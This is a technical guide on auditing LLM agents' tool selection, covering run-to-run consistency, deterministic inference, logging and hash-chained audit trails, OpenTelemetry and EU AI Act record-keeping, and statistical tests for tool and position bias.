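Here $s_j$ is the list of tools in run $j$, and $d$ is the number of edits needed to turn one list into another. If one run searches the emails, looks up a contact and creates a calendar event, and another skips the contact lookup, the lists differ by one edit out of three, so their similarity is 0.67.

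The average of 0.87 given earlier uses this measure. The argument score, which averaged 0.69, counts only exact matches, so "Alice" and "alice" are different even if the tool treats them the same. It also falls to zero at any step where two runs call different tools, so the two scores overlap. Tool sequence scores ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini. For vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, the averages fell to 0.79 for tools and 0.52 for arguments.

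We can learn little from these scores about how agents choose between equivalent tools, because most of the ten tools in the study did different jobs. A high score also doesn't mean that the choice is fair. When every run makes a single call, tool sequence similarity is the fraction of pairs of runs that picked the same tool. Of the three invented weather agents from earlier, the Fixed agent would score 1, the Leaning agent about 0.37 and the Even agent about 0.16.

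Consistent tool sequences were associated with correct results. Yagubyan grouped the runs by model and task and found that groups with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90 were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with correctness. However, the correlation for tool sequences was only 0.32, which corresponds to about 10% of the variation, and some of that correlation may come from the scoring. A run that leaves out a required tool counts as incorrect, and the same omission makes it less similar to runs that include the tool. Difficult tasks could also lower both consistency and correctness. The comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show that a run that differs from the others in its group is the incorrect one.

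The study also reports that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, and it recommends monitoring those steps. But the runs were short, averaging 1.9 calls on easy tasks and 3.0 on hard ones. Two runs of about three calls can first differ at any of the three calls, or afterward if one run stops and the other continues. If these four points were equally likely, half of the differences would begin in the first two steps. For runs of about two calls, two-thirds would. The reported 60% falls between these figures, so it isn't evidence that the first two steps are especially unstable. A monitor that checked only those steps would cover most of a typical run but still miss the other 40% of differences.

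### Making the server repeatable

Using *batch-invariant kernels* is one way to remove the effect of batch size. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the processor, and a batch-invariant one adds numbers in the same order however many requests it handles. Using these kernels made all 1,000 of He's answers identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one component.

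LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's deterministic mode, which is based on this work. When Gond and colleagues tested the mode on Llama-3.1-8B, it generated 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than the ordinary mode. The mode also slows down requests that don't need repeatable output. When only one of eleven simultaneous requests needed it, the server's speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

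Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, avoids most of this overhead by checking the output afterwards. The server generates tokens in the usual fast way, then recalculates them in passes of a fixed size so that numbers are always added in the same order. If the two versions agree, the server sends the tokens to the user. If they disagree, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next token from the checking pass and generates the rest again. The server also replaces the stored calculations from the fast pass with those from the checking pass, because rounding differences could otherwise affect later tokens.

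In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second. When every request needed repeatable output, it regenerated 10.97% of the tokens in one of eight workloads and less than 2.5% in each of the others. In one of the eight workloads, it was 6% slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. Checking more tokens at a time is more efficient per token, but more of them must be discarded after a mismatch. In a separate test, regenerated tokens rose from 6.81% with checks of 32 tokens to 46.41% with checks of 256. The researchers evaluated the system only on Llama-3.1-8B, so its overhead on much larger models is unknown.

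Even with the order of addition fixed within one setup, a different type of processor may round differently. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) therefore specifies the processor type, driver version, software container, decoding settings and seed for every request, and uses kernels that fix the order of addition. In the company's own test on Nvidia H100 processors, the results of 10,000 runs matched exactly. No results matched between an H100 and an older A100. The text may still have matched in some of these runs, because the comparison included the logits, which differed by only about one part in ten million. The reported tests varied the machine and the number of processors, but the paper doesn't mention varying the load from other users, which is the cause that He identified.

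Alves and colleagues report that their kernels run at 95% to 98% of the speed of Nvidia's standard ones. Kernels by He were about 20% slower on matrix multiplication in He's own test, and Gond and colleagues measured a 63% loss in the peak speed of He's kernels. The tests used different kernels and conditions, so an operator would have to measure the slowdown on their own system.

Another approach is to restrict the agent instead of changing the server. Mandl and colleagues describe an experiment by Dhage in which forcing the choice of tool or validating the output had mixed effects on repeatability. Checking the agent's plan against a fixed format before it called any tools made most of the tested setups fully reproducible.

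Repeatable serving helps an investigation most if the operator had already turned it on when the incident happened. If the original call ran on an ordinary busy server, a deterministic rerun will give the same answer every time, but it may not be the answer the agent gave that day. The investigator then has to repeat the request many times under ordinary conditions to estimate how often the agent makes the choice it made in the incident. Someone with their own copy of the model can remove the effect of batch size from a comparison of two prompts by processing the requests one at a time, which is too slow for serving the public but practical for a few hundred test runs.

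## What to log so that a choice can be reconstructed

To explain why an agent called weather service B instead of A, an investigator needs a record of what the model received, what it wrote and what the surrounding software did with its answer, as well as the tool calls that the agent carried out. A list of the tool calls alone is enough to check a bill or find a crash, but not to repeat the request under its original conditions.

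### The record for one choice

The table below is an invented record for the Paris question. The search component scored the five weather services and passed the top four to the model. The model chose B, but B didn't respond in time, so the software called A. Several entries are *hashes*, short codes that a program calculates from a text. Changing a single character of the text gives a completely different hash, and finding two texts with the same hash is practically impossible.

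| Field | Entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Run 4417, step 1, 6 October 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | Which choice this is and what came before it |
| Request as sent | File `9c41…` | The exact prompt and tool definitions |
| Search results | B 0.91, A 0.89, D 0.84, C 0.82, E 0.79; top four kept | Whether the search removed a suitable tool |
| Tools offered, in order | B, A, D, C | Which tools the model could have picked, and from which positions |
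| Metadata hashes | B `51e0…`, A `c7d2…`, D `08fa…`, C `e993…` | Whether a provider has edited its tool's name, description or parameters |
| Model | Requested `example-latest`; provider reported `example-2026-09-14` | Whether the model changed between two runs |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1, top-p 1, tool call optional | How much variation to expect |
| Seed | 7316 | Whether a rerun can use the same random draw |
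| Raw output | File `2b7e…` | What the model wrote, including any reasoning the provider returned |
| Log probabilities | B −0.67, A −0.82, D −3.5, C −4.6 | Whether the choice was a near tie (here 51% to 44%) |
| Parsed call | `weather_b`, `location: "Paris"` | Whether the software read the model's text correctly |
| Result | No response after 10 seconds | Whether the tool worked |
| Retry or override | Fallback rule called `weather_a`, which succeeded | Whether the model or the software determined the final tool |
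| Previous record's hash | `f08d…` | Whether someone has changed the log |

If the model chooses tool B, but B times out and the software runs tool A instead, a count of completed calls would credit the request to A. If B often times out, the count would show a preference for A that the model doesn't have. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that stores the call the model proposed separately from the one the software ran. It also records which rules and people approved the call, what the call changed, which sources the agent had read, which code versions were running and which other agent, if any, had delegated the task. The system's eight fields don't include the decoding settings or the list of tools offered, so an auditor of tool selection would have to add them.

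In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) propose a common record format with some other useful fields. One field records whether the model, the software, a second agent or the user took the step. For actions, another field holds an identifier for the server's stored calculations from earlier text, or a note that the server doesn't reveal that identifier. Reusing stored calculations can change the rounding, so this field may help explain why a rerun gave a different result. Shah and Kathrotia also save hashes of the tool definitions whenever the software assembles a prompt.

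The software should save an exact copy of each request it sends, before any logging tool shortens it. When an outside provider runs the model, this copy is incomplete because the provider's interface adds text, such as the opening sentence in Anthropic's template. If the request doesn't set a temperature, the software should log that it was unset and record the provider's default at the time.

### Tools the agent didn't pick

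Suppose an agent handles 1,000 weather requests and calls tool A 600 times, B 300 times and C 100 times. The search component offered A and B every time, but offered C in only 125 of the requests. When C was offered, the agent picked it 80% of the time, compared with 60% for A. The model favours C, and C's provider is losing calls because the search rarely offers it. Someone who saw only the call counts would conclude that A was six times as popular as C.

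The denominator of a tool's selection share should count only the requests in which the agent could have picked that tool. The log should therefore include the full list of tools available for every request, even when the model called none. An auditor can't recover these lists from the catalogue, because providers may have added, removed or edited tools since the request.

Offered tools and picked tools should go in separate fields. In an unstructured log, a text search for `weather_b` finds every prompt that listed B as well as every call to it. Bindschaedler and colleagues had a similar problem searching the log of a simulated incident for safety checks. A text search returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a query on a named field returned only that one. They planted the incident themselves and compared their system with plain text logs, so the gap may be smaller for a commercial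 logging product.

### Three kinds of replay

*Replay* means reconstructing or rerunning a recorded choice to see whether the same result follows. People use the word for three different procedures, and each proves something different.

**Feeding back stored outputs** means rerunning the agent's software with the saved model outputs and tool results in place of live ones. In the Paris example, the software reads the saved call to B, receives the saved timeout and calls A again, which confirms that the fallback rule led to the final call. The replay doesn't show why the model chose B, because the model isn't run. If the software does something different this time, either someone has changed it or the log is missing something the software uses, such as the length of the timeout.

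**Rerunning the same model** means sending it the saved request again with the same settings and seed. If a long reply comes back word for word, that is strong evidence that the saved request and settings are correct, since a long reply rarely repeats by chance. If only the tool choice matches, the evidence is much weaker. An agent that picks B 90% of the time under many conditions will probably pick B again even if the saved request is wrong. A different choice also proves little on an ordinary server, where rounding or an ignored seed can change the answer. On a server set up for repeatable output, a different choice means the record is wrong or the model, software or hardware has changed.

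**Resampling** means sending the same request many times with different seeds to estimate how often the agent chooses each tool. Suppose an agent is resampled after an incident and makes the harmful choice in 4 of 200 runs. Its true rate is probably between about 1% and 5%, so the choice is unusual but will recur if the agent gets thousands of similar requests. If the agent makes the harmful choice in 190 of the 200 runs, that choice is its normal behaviour.

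An investigator can also resend the logged requests and compare how often the model chooses each tool with how often it did in the log. If tool A's share was 60% over 1,000 logged requests and is 20% when they are resent, chance can't explain the difference. The model may have changed, or the log may be missing something that affected the original choices. Matching shares suggest that neither happened, but they can't prove why a particular run ended as it did.

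In a long task, an investigator may need to combine these procedures. To study the agent's seventh choice, for example, they can feed the model the stored results of the first six steps and resample only the seventh. They should stop each run once the model has written its call, since executing it in 200 runs could send 200 emails. If the provider has withdrawn the model, feeding back stored outputs is the only procedure left.

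### How a hash chain protects the log

An operator accused of steering requests to its own weather service has a motive to alter the log. A *hash chain* makes many alterations detectable:

1. The software writes the first record and calculates its hash.
2. It copies that hash into the second record and then calculates the hash of the whole second record.
3. It does the same for each later record, so every hash depends on all the records before it.
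4. An auditor recalculates the hashes in order and compares each one with the copy in the next record.

If $r_i$ is the content of record $i$, $H$ is the hash function and the bars mean joining two pieces of text, the hash of each record is

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

If someone changes "B" to "A" in the second record, that record's hash no longer matches the copy in the third. Swapping two records or deleting one from the middle also causes a mismatch.

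A hash chain can't reveal a change to its last record, because no record follows it. If someone cuts records off the end of the log, the rest still form a valid chain. Negi and Beshane (2026) note in *PerceptFence* that the check on their screen-sharing assistant's hash-chained log accepts a shortened log and even an empty one. Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also change one record and recalculate all the later hashes. The chain also can't reveal an event that the software never logged.

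Keeping some of the hashes outside the operator's control, known as *anchoring*, helps detect a rewritten log or missing records at its end. *Agent Flight Recorder* combines the hashes of every 100 records into a single 32-byte value and publishes it on a public blockchain. It combines them in a *Merkle tree*, hashing the records' hashes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value remains. The operator can then prove that a record belongs to a batch by disclosing that record and seven hashes, without revealing the other 99 records. Each published value also depends on the one before, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap.

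Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the system by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The hash chain alone detected every reordering but missed one of ten edits and one of ten deletions, both at the final event. Checking against the stored hashes for each batch detected those two as well. Neither method could detect a *fork*, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. Comparing the logs with the published values detected all ten forks.

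An intruder can still rewrite records that the system hasn't yet anchored. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave a window of 100 seconds. The researchers estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of this size would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Batches of ten would shorten the window to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

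Many operators won't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain and storage that nobody can overwrite are enough for internal audits. If both sides already trust the same auditor or timestamping service, the operator can deposit the hashes there, which may cost less. A public blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust.

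The extra processing is negligible for most agents. In tests on synthetic events, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The increase is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the paper's abstract presents the full system's totals as the increase. On 38 events from real coding agents, the increase was about 14 microseconds. Closing a batch and signing the value for publication took around 30 milliseconds, but this happens once per 100 events and can run in the background.

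Even an anchored log may have been false or incomplete from the start. An auditor can look for missing events by comparing the log with records the operator doesn't control. If service A's invoice lists 12,400 calls in a month and the log has only 12,100, the log is missing 300 calls. The model provider's usage records are a better check on requests in which the agent called no tool.

### Full text, hashes or a sample

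A hash can show that a tool's description changed, but not what the earlier text was, so rerunning a request requires the full text. At about four bytes per token, the 55,000 tokens of tool definitions in Anthropic's example take up roughly 220 kilobytes per request, or 220 gigabytes for a million requests. The operator can avoid most of this storage by saving each distinct definition once and putting only its hash in each record. For the 58 tools in that example, the hashes take up less than 2 kilobytes per request.

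These hashes should cover the definitions exactly as the software sent them. *Agent Flight Recorder* converts its events to a standard format before hashing them, so that two ways of writing the same data give the same hash. This suits most logs, but it could hide a change in the order of a tool's parameters, which reaches the model and might affect its choice.

Tool definitions rarely contain personal data, but users' messages and tool results often do. An operator can therefore keep the definitions for years and delete the messages much sooner. Once the messages are deleted, an auditor can still calculate each tool's share of selections but can't rerun the requests. Replacing a short message with its hash offers little privacy, because anyone can hash a list of likely messages and look for a match. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key, so it prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

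*Agent Flight Recorder* can encrypt the full content of each event with a separate key and keep it apart from the hash chain. The operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. The name of the tool remains readable, so the auditor can count the calls to each tool without any keys. Calculating selection shares also requires the lists of tools offered. The auditor should choose which events to open, preferably at random, because the operator could pick the ones that look fair.

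To delete an event's data under this scheme, the operator must destroy or replace the key for the whole batch as well as delete the event's own key. The event key is derived from the batch key, so the operator could otherwise recreate it. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying the keys would satisfy EU data protection law.

Operators with heavy traffic may log only a sample of requests. A random 1% sample of a million requests leaves 10,000 records, enough to estimate a share near 50% to within about one percentage point. But if a request leads to an incident, there is only a 1% chance that it was logged.

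Logging failed calls at a higher rate than successful ones can badly distort each tool's apparent share of calls. Suppose tools A and B each get 10,000 calls, 1% of A's calls and 5% of B's fail, and the operator keeps every failure but only 1% of successes. The log then has about 199 records for A and 595 for B, so B appears to get about 75% of the calls. If each record includes its probability of being kept, an auditor can correct this by counting each logged success 100 times.

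### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, and an operator may already have software that uses them. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the model the provider reports, the temperature, top-p and top-k in each *span*, the record of one operation such as a call to a model. The conventions require the seed if the request includes one, though they describe requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

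The conventions make most of the data needed to audit tool selection optional, including the prompt, the model's output, the call's arguments and result, and the scores from a search. They advise against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. The span for running a tool includes the name and description of the tool that the agent picked but nothing about the others. An operator who keeps the defaults can therefore count how often the agent picked each tool, but not how often each tool was offered. The conventions also have no standard field for log probabilities.

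OpenTelemetry recommends storing prompts and outputs separately and referencing them in the spans when data volume or privacy is a concern in production. This fits well with storing each tool definition once. The conventions also let logging software shorten messages, which an operator who wants to rerun requests should turn off.

An auditor should check which version of the conventions the operator's software follows. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added tool definitions and version 1.40 added spans for searches, so older software may lack one or both. The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026, which had no official release as of 21 August.

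### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Some operators will also have a legal duty to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on the market and oversee its operation (Prighter, *Article 12 Record-keeping*).

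These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them after the original deadline for many systems had been set for 2 August 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Article 12 applies from |
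|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems (Annex III) | Employment, education, credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products (Annex I) | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2028 |

An agent that looks up the weather would normally fall outside these categories, but one that chooses between scoring services to assess loan applicants might fall within them. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or blockchains. Article 12 sets purposes for logging but doesn't specify which fields to record for tool selection, so a log could conceivably satisfy the law without listing the tools the agent passed over.

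*Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company Bauer Group, says that organisations using a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months. An operator who wants to compare how often each tool was chosen this year and last year needs to keep at least the tool lists and choices for longer.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions aren't enough when people work with high-risk AI systems. The paper attributes many serious failures to unclear roles or poor oversight rather than to a single output. So if a person can approve or change an agent's choice of tool, the operator should also log what that person saw and decided.

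## Measuring whether selection is biased

An auditor can measure bias by giving an agent several equivalent tools and many requests that any of them could handle, then comparing its choices with those of an unbiased selector. The benchmark by Blankenstein and colleagues is a useful model. A test of this kind has six steps:

1. Find tools that do the same job. The researchers searched a catalogue of RapidAPI services for ones with similar descriptions, had GPT-4 flag any that couldn't perform the shared task, and checked the results by hand. They kept 10 groups of 5 tools.
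2. Write requests that every tool in the group can handle and that favour none of them. GPT-4 wrote 100 per group. Where its requests leaned toward one provider, it filled in neutral templates instead, and the researchers reviewed all 1,000 requests by hand.
3. Rotate the tool list (ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB and so on) so that each tool holds each position once for every request.
4. Run the agent on every request with every rotation. This took 500 runs per group, and the researchers did the whole experiment three times for each of seven models.
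5. Count the calls by tool and by list position.
6. Test whether the counts differ from an equal split by more than chance would explain.

Blankenstein and colleagues report how much the scores varied between the three repeats, but they didn't test them against chance.

GPT-4 judged whether the tools were equivalent by reading their descriptions. An auditor with only a few tools can check directly by sending every request to every tool. For example, if one weather service can't find small towns, the test should exclude requests about small towns.

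Some runs will end without a call to any of the tools. Li and colleagues excluded these runs, which made up at most 1.3% of trials for any task and model. If the fraction is much larger, the auditor should report it for each list order, because the agent may skip the tools more often when a particular tool comes first.

Five tools can appear in 120 orders, and rotation uses only five of them. However, rotation doesn't balance which tool comes before which. A comes before B in four of the five rotations, so a model that considers only A and B and takes whichever comes first would pick A 80% of the time and seem to strongly prefer it. Adding the same five lists in reverse fixes this, because each tool then comes before any given other tool in half of the lists. The effect may be small in practice. When Blankenstein and colleagues compared rotations with random orders for GPT-3.5, no tool's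 share changed by more than about ten percentage points.

### Scores for tools and positions

The benchmark's tool score is the total variation distance between the agent's selection shares and an equal split. If there are $K$ tools and $P_i$ is the share of tool $i$, the score is

$$\delta_{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

The tool score is the fraction of calls that would have to move to other tools to make the tools' shares equal. The position score applies the same formula to the share of calls that went to each place in the list. The combined score is the average of the two.

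With five tools, the tool and position scores can each range from 0 to 0.8. An agent that sends every call to one tool scores 0.8 rather than 1 because that tool would get a fifth of the calls even if selection were uniform. In general, the maximum for $K$ tools is $1 - 1/K$, which is 0.5 for two tools. An auditor comparing tests with different numbers of tools should first divide each score by its maximum.

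The combined score is harder to interpret. An agent that always picks service A has a tool score of 0.8 and a position score of 0, because rotation puts A in every position equally often. An agent that always picks the first tool has the reverse scores, so both agents get a combined score of 0.4. Blankenstein and colleagues take combined scores of 0.3 to 0.4 to mean that 30% to 40% of the selection probability would have to move to achieve fairness, but for either of these agents, 80% would have to move.

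These are the averages over all ten groups and three repeats, from the least to the most biased model:

| Model | Tool score | Position score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
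| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

The separate tool and position scores are more useful than the combined score. Qwen3 235B and GPT-4.1 mini have almost identical tool scores, so Qwen's much lower combined score comes entirely from position. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ties for the worst combined score even though it has the lowest tool score. Shuffling the tool list would help DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp most and Qwen3 235B least.

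Five of the models (those from Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Qwen, plus GPT-4.1 mini) tended to favour the same tools, so a provider that one of them rarely picks can't count on the others to make up the lost calls.

### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced all seven. The more recent studies use different designs, so their results can't simply extend the table.

In one of the tests that Li and colleagues ran in August and September 2026, models chose among three tools that differed only in name, each for filing an issue in a software project. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus picked the first-listed tool in 79% to 96% of trials, compared with 33% for an equal split. Their position scores were therefore about 0.46 to 0.63, or 69% to 94% of the maximum for three tools. The highest position score in the table above, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's 0.504, is 63%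 of its maximum. These results don't prove that position bias has grown, because the two sets of tools were different. Li and colleagues' tools were nearly identical, which left the models little except position to choose by, while the RapidAPI services had descriptions written by different companies.

*Advertising to Agents* also found strong position bias when two listings were identical. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini each picked the first-listed tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second, or roughly 86% to 14%. In an exploratory test, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time, although it always picked the first tool in some of Li and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different tasks and listings, which evidently reversed the direction of the bias. An auditor therefore has to measure position bias in the agent under review,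 since published results for the same model may show a bias in the opposite direction.

Preferences for particular tools can also be large in recent tests. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) tested ten groups of five equivalent servers. In each group, one server's description followed the paper's proposed standard. That server got 72% of selections on average, so the average tool score must have been at least 0.52.

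### Checking the counts against chance

Suppose an auditor sends an agent 100 different weather requests, once each, with the list order balanced. The agent picks the five services 34, 22, 18, 15 and 11 times. An equal split would be 20 each, so the differences are 14, 2, −2, −5 and −9. Ignoring the signs, they add up to 32. Half of that is 16 calls out of 100, which gives a tool score of 0.16.

The usual test for such counts is the chi-square test. It squares each difference between the observed count $O_i$ and the expected count $E_i$, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

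$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i} = \frac{196+4+4+25+81}{20} = 15.5$$

The test has four degrees of freedom, because the counts must total 100 and so any four of them determine the fifth. The p-value is about 0.004, meaning that an unbiased selector would produce counts at least this uneven about 4 times in 1,000. This is good evidence of bias, though the test doesn't show whether the bias comes from the tools' names, their descriptions or something else.

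The tool score of 0.16 is harder to judge by itself, because even an unbiased selector rarely scores 0. Its average score from chance alone is the *noise floor*, which for $n$ independent runs is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{2\pi n}}$$

For five tools, the noise floor is about 0.17 at 20 runs, 0.08 at 100 and 0.036 at 500. Halving it takes four times as many runs. At 100 runs, an unbiased selector would score above 0.13 only about one time in twenty, so a score of 0.16 is unusual. At 20 runs, the same score would be slightly below an unbiased selector's average.

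Averaging scores across several groups doesn't lower the average score an unbiased model would get by chance. Scores are never negative, so a chance skew toward tool A in one group can't cancel a chance skew toward tool B in another. An unbiased model tested on ten groups, with 500 independent runs per group, would still average about 0.036. The lowest score in Blankenstein and colleagues' table, Qwen3 235B's position score of 0.168, is well above that.

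Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten groups and a 5% threshold for each, an unbiased agent would fail at least one test about 40% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can apply standard corrections for this across all of an auditor's comparisons.

### Why repeats of one request count for less

The chi-square test and the noise floor both assume independent runs, but five runs of the same request usually aren't independent. If an agent always sends "What is the weather in Paris?" to service B, repeating that request adds no information about how the agent treats other requests. *GYROval* uses the term *pseudoreplication* for the mistake of pooling such repeats as if they were independent.

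How much the repeats are worth depends on the *within-request correlation* $\rho$, the share of the total variation in the choices that lies between requests rather than between repeats of one request. It is 0 if repeats of a request are no more alike than runs of different requests, and 1 if the agent always repeats its choice. For $n$ requests with $m$ runs each, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the equivalent number of independent observations as

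$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 100 requests are run five times each and runs of the same request have a correlation of 0.6, the 500 runs give as much information as about 147 independent runs (500 / 3.4). The noise floor rises from 0.036 to about 0.066, and the margin of error on a 20% share grows from about 3.5 percentage points to 6.5.

Ignoring the correlation can make noise look like bias. Suppose the counts of 34, 22, 18, 15 and 11 came from 20 requests run five times each, again with a correlation of 0.6. A rough correction is to divide the chi-square value by 3.4, which reduces it from 15.5 to about 4.6. The p-value rises from 0.004 to about 0.34, so the counts are no longer evidence of bias.

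A correlation of 0.6 is plausible for agents, although the available measurements are for correct answers rather than tool choice. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which ran most of its agents 64 times per question, reports correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on a set of general assistant tasks and between 0.50 and 0.71 on questions that required combining several documents. Auditors should estimate the correlation from their own runs, since it may be quite different for a choice among weather services.

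If the number of runs is limited, it is better to spend them on new requests than on repeats. With the same correlation, 500 requests run once are worth 500 observations, 100 requests run five times are worth 147, and 20 requests run 25 times are worth only about 32. Mustahsan and colleagues explain this by splitting the variance of the average into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

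Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between requests and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between repeats. When the total number of runs $nm$ is fixed, only the first term can change, and it shrinks as the number of requests grows. The auditor still needs to repeat some requests to estimate the correlation.

Rotating the list complicates this because the five runs of a request are not exact repeats. An agent that always takes the first tool picks each of the five tools once per request, so its tool counts are equal. The within-request correlation for tools is then negative, and the counts are more even than independent runs would produce. For positions, the correlation is 1 because every run picks the first position. The auditor should therefore estimate the correlation separately for the tool and position scores.

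### Tests that allow for repeats

One way to account for repeated runs is to resample whole requests instead of single runs. This means drawing requests at random from the test, with replacement, keeping all the runs of each request together, and recalculating the selection shares. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results shows how precise the shares are. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether models write code for services linked to the companies that made the models, keeping the five outputs for each prompt together. *evalci* has a ready-made function for it.

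Resampling gives a sensible interval for a tool's share, but it can't test whether the tool score is above zero, because almost every resample of an unbiased agent's runs would also score above zero. A relabelling test can do this. In each round, the computer randomly shuffles the names A to E separately for each request, applies the same shuffle to all of that request's runs, and recalculates the score across all requests. The p-value is the fraction of several thousand rounds that score at least as high as the real data. Each request's runs are relabelled together, so an agent with a different fixed favourite for each request won't appear to have an overall favourite just because there were many runs.

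Published intervals don't always include this adjustment. Li and colleagues treated all their trials as independent when calculating intervals. In the three-tool comparisons, each of 50 requests appeared six times for each kind of metadata. If the within-request correlation were 0.6, the intervals should be twice as wide. Effects whose intervals barely exclude zero are therefore uncertain, though position preferences of 90% or more would still be clear after the correction.

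The adjustment needs a reasonable number of requests. A cluster is a set of related results, such as the runs of one request, and *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for standard methods. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared intervals from different methods in simulations, and only those from a Bayesian model that included the clusters were reliable at every sample size.

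The number of tool groups can matter more than the number of requests. Blankenstein and colleagues have 100 requests per group, which is ample for measuring how a model chooses among the five weather services. But they have only ten groups for estimating how it would treat equivalent tools in general, and running more weather requests wouldn't improve that estimate.

An audit should count each conversation as one unit. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* found that an agent's earlier choices lead it to reuse the same tools later, even after unrelated exchanges. If an agent picks service A at the start of a conversation and calls it nine more times, counting calls would record one preference ten times.

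### Two ways to reach an even split

An agent that splits its calls evenly between two tools may be choosing at random on every request, or it may always use tool A for half of the requests and tool B for the other half. One run per request can't distinguish these cases, so the auditor has to repeat requests with the same tool list in the same order.

Suppose each agent handles 100 requests, five times each. The first agent will make the same choice all five times on only about 6 of the requests, because the chance of five matching coin flips is 1 in 16. The second agent will do so on all 100. The within-request correlation is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

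The difference matters to users even if both tools' providers get equal revenue. A user who asks the second agent about Paris will get the same service every time, even if that service forecasts Paris poorly. The second agent's pattern could also mean that the tools aren't fully equivalent. If the agent sends European cities to A and American ones to B, the auditor should check whether each service is better in its own region before calling the pattern a bias.

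If the tools stay in the same order across repeats, an agent that always takes the first-listed tool looks just like the second agent. Swapping the order distinguishes them, because the agent that takes the first-listed tool changes its choice on every request.

Swapping the order of the options doesn't by itself separate position bias from randomness. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments in which models chose between two texts, with every pair shown in both orders. Across 27 sets of runs, the choice differed between the two orders for 8% to 84% of pairs, with a median of 40%. An agent that chose at random would change its choice on about half of the pairs, so a figure near 40% could reflect randomness as well as position bias. Order did have an effect in 18 of the 27 sets, where the text written by a model won significantly more or less often when it came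 first. An auditor can separate position bias from randomness for each request by running each order several times.

### Tools the agent rarely picks

Some audits test whether an agent ever picks a particular tool, such as one that charges ten times as much as the others. If the agent picks it in 1% of runs, the chance that it never does so in $n$ independent runs is $0.99^n$, which is 37% for 100 runs. The auditor needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the agent pick the tool at least once. If the agent picks it in only 0.1% of runs, the auditor needs 2,995.

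The same calculation gives an upper bound when the agent never picks the tool. After $n$ runs without a pick, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$, which is about 1% for 300 runs. At that rate, an agent that handles a million requests a month could still call the tool up to 10,000 times. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

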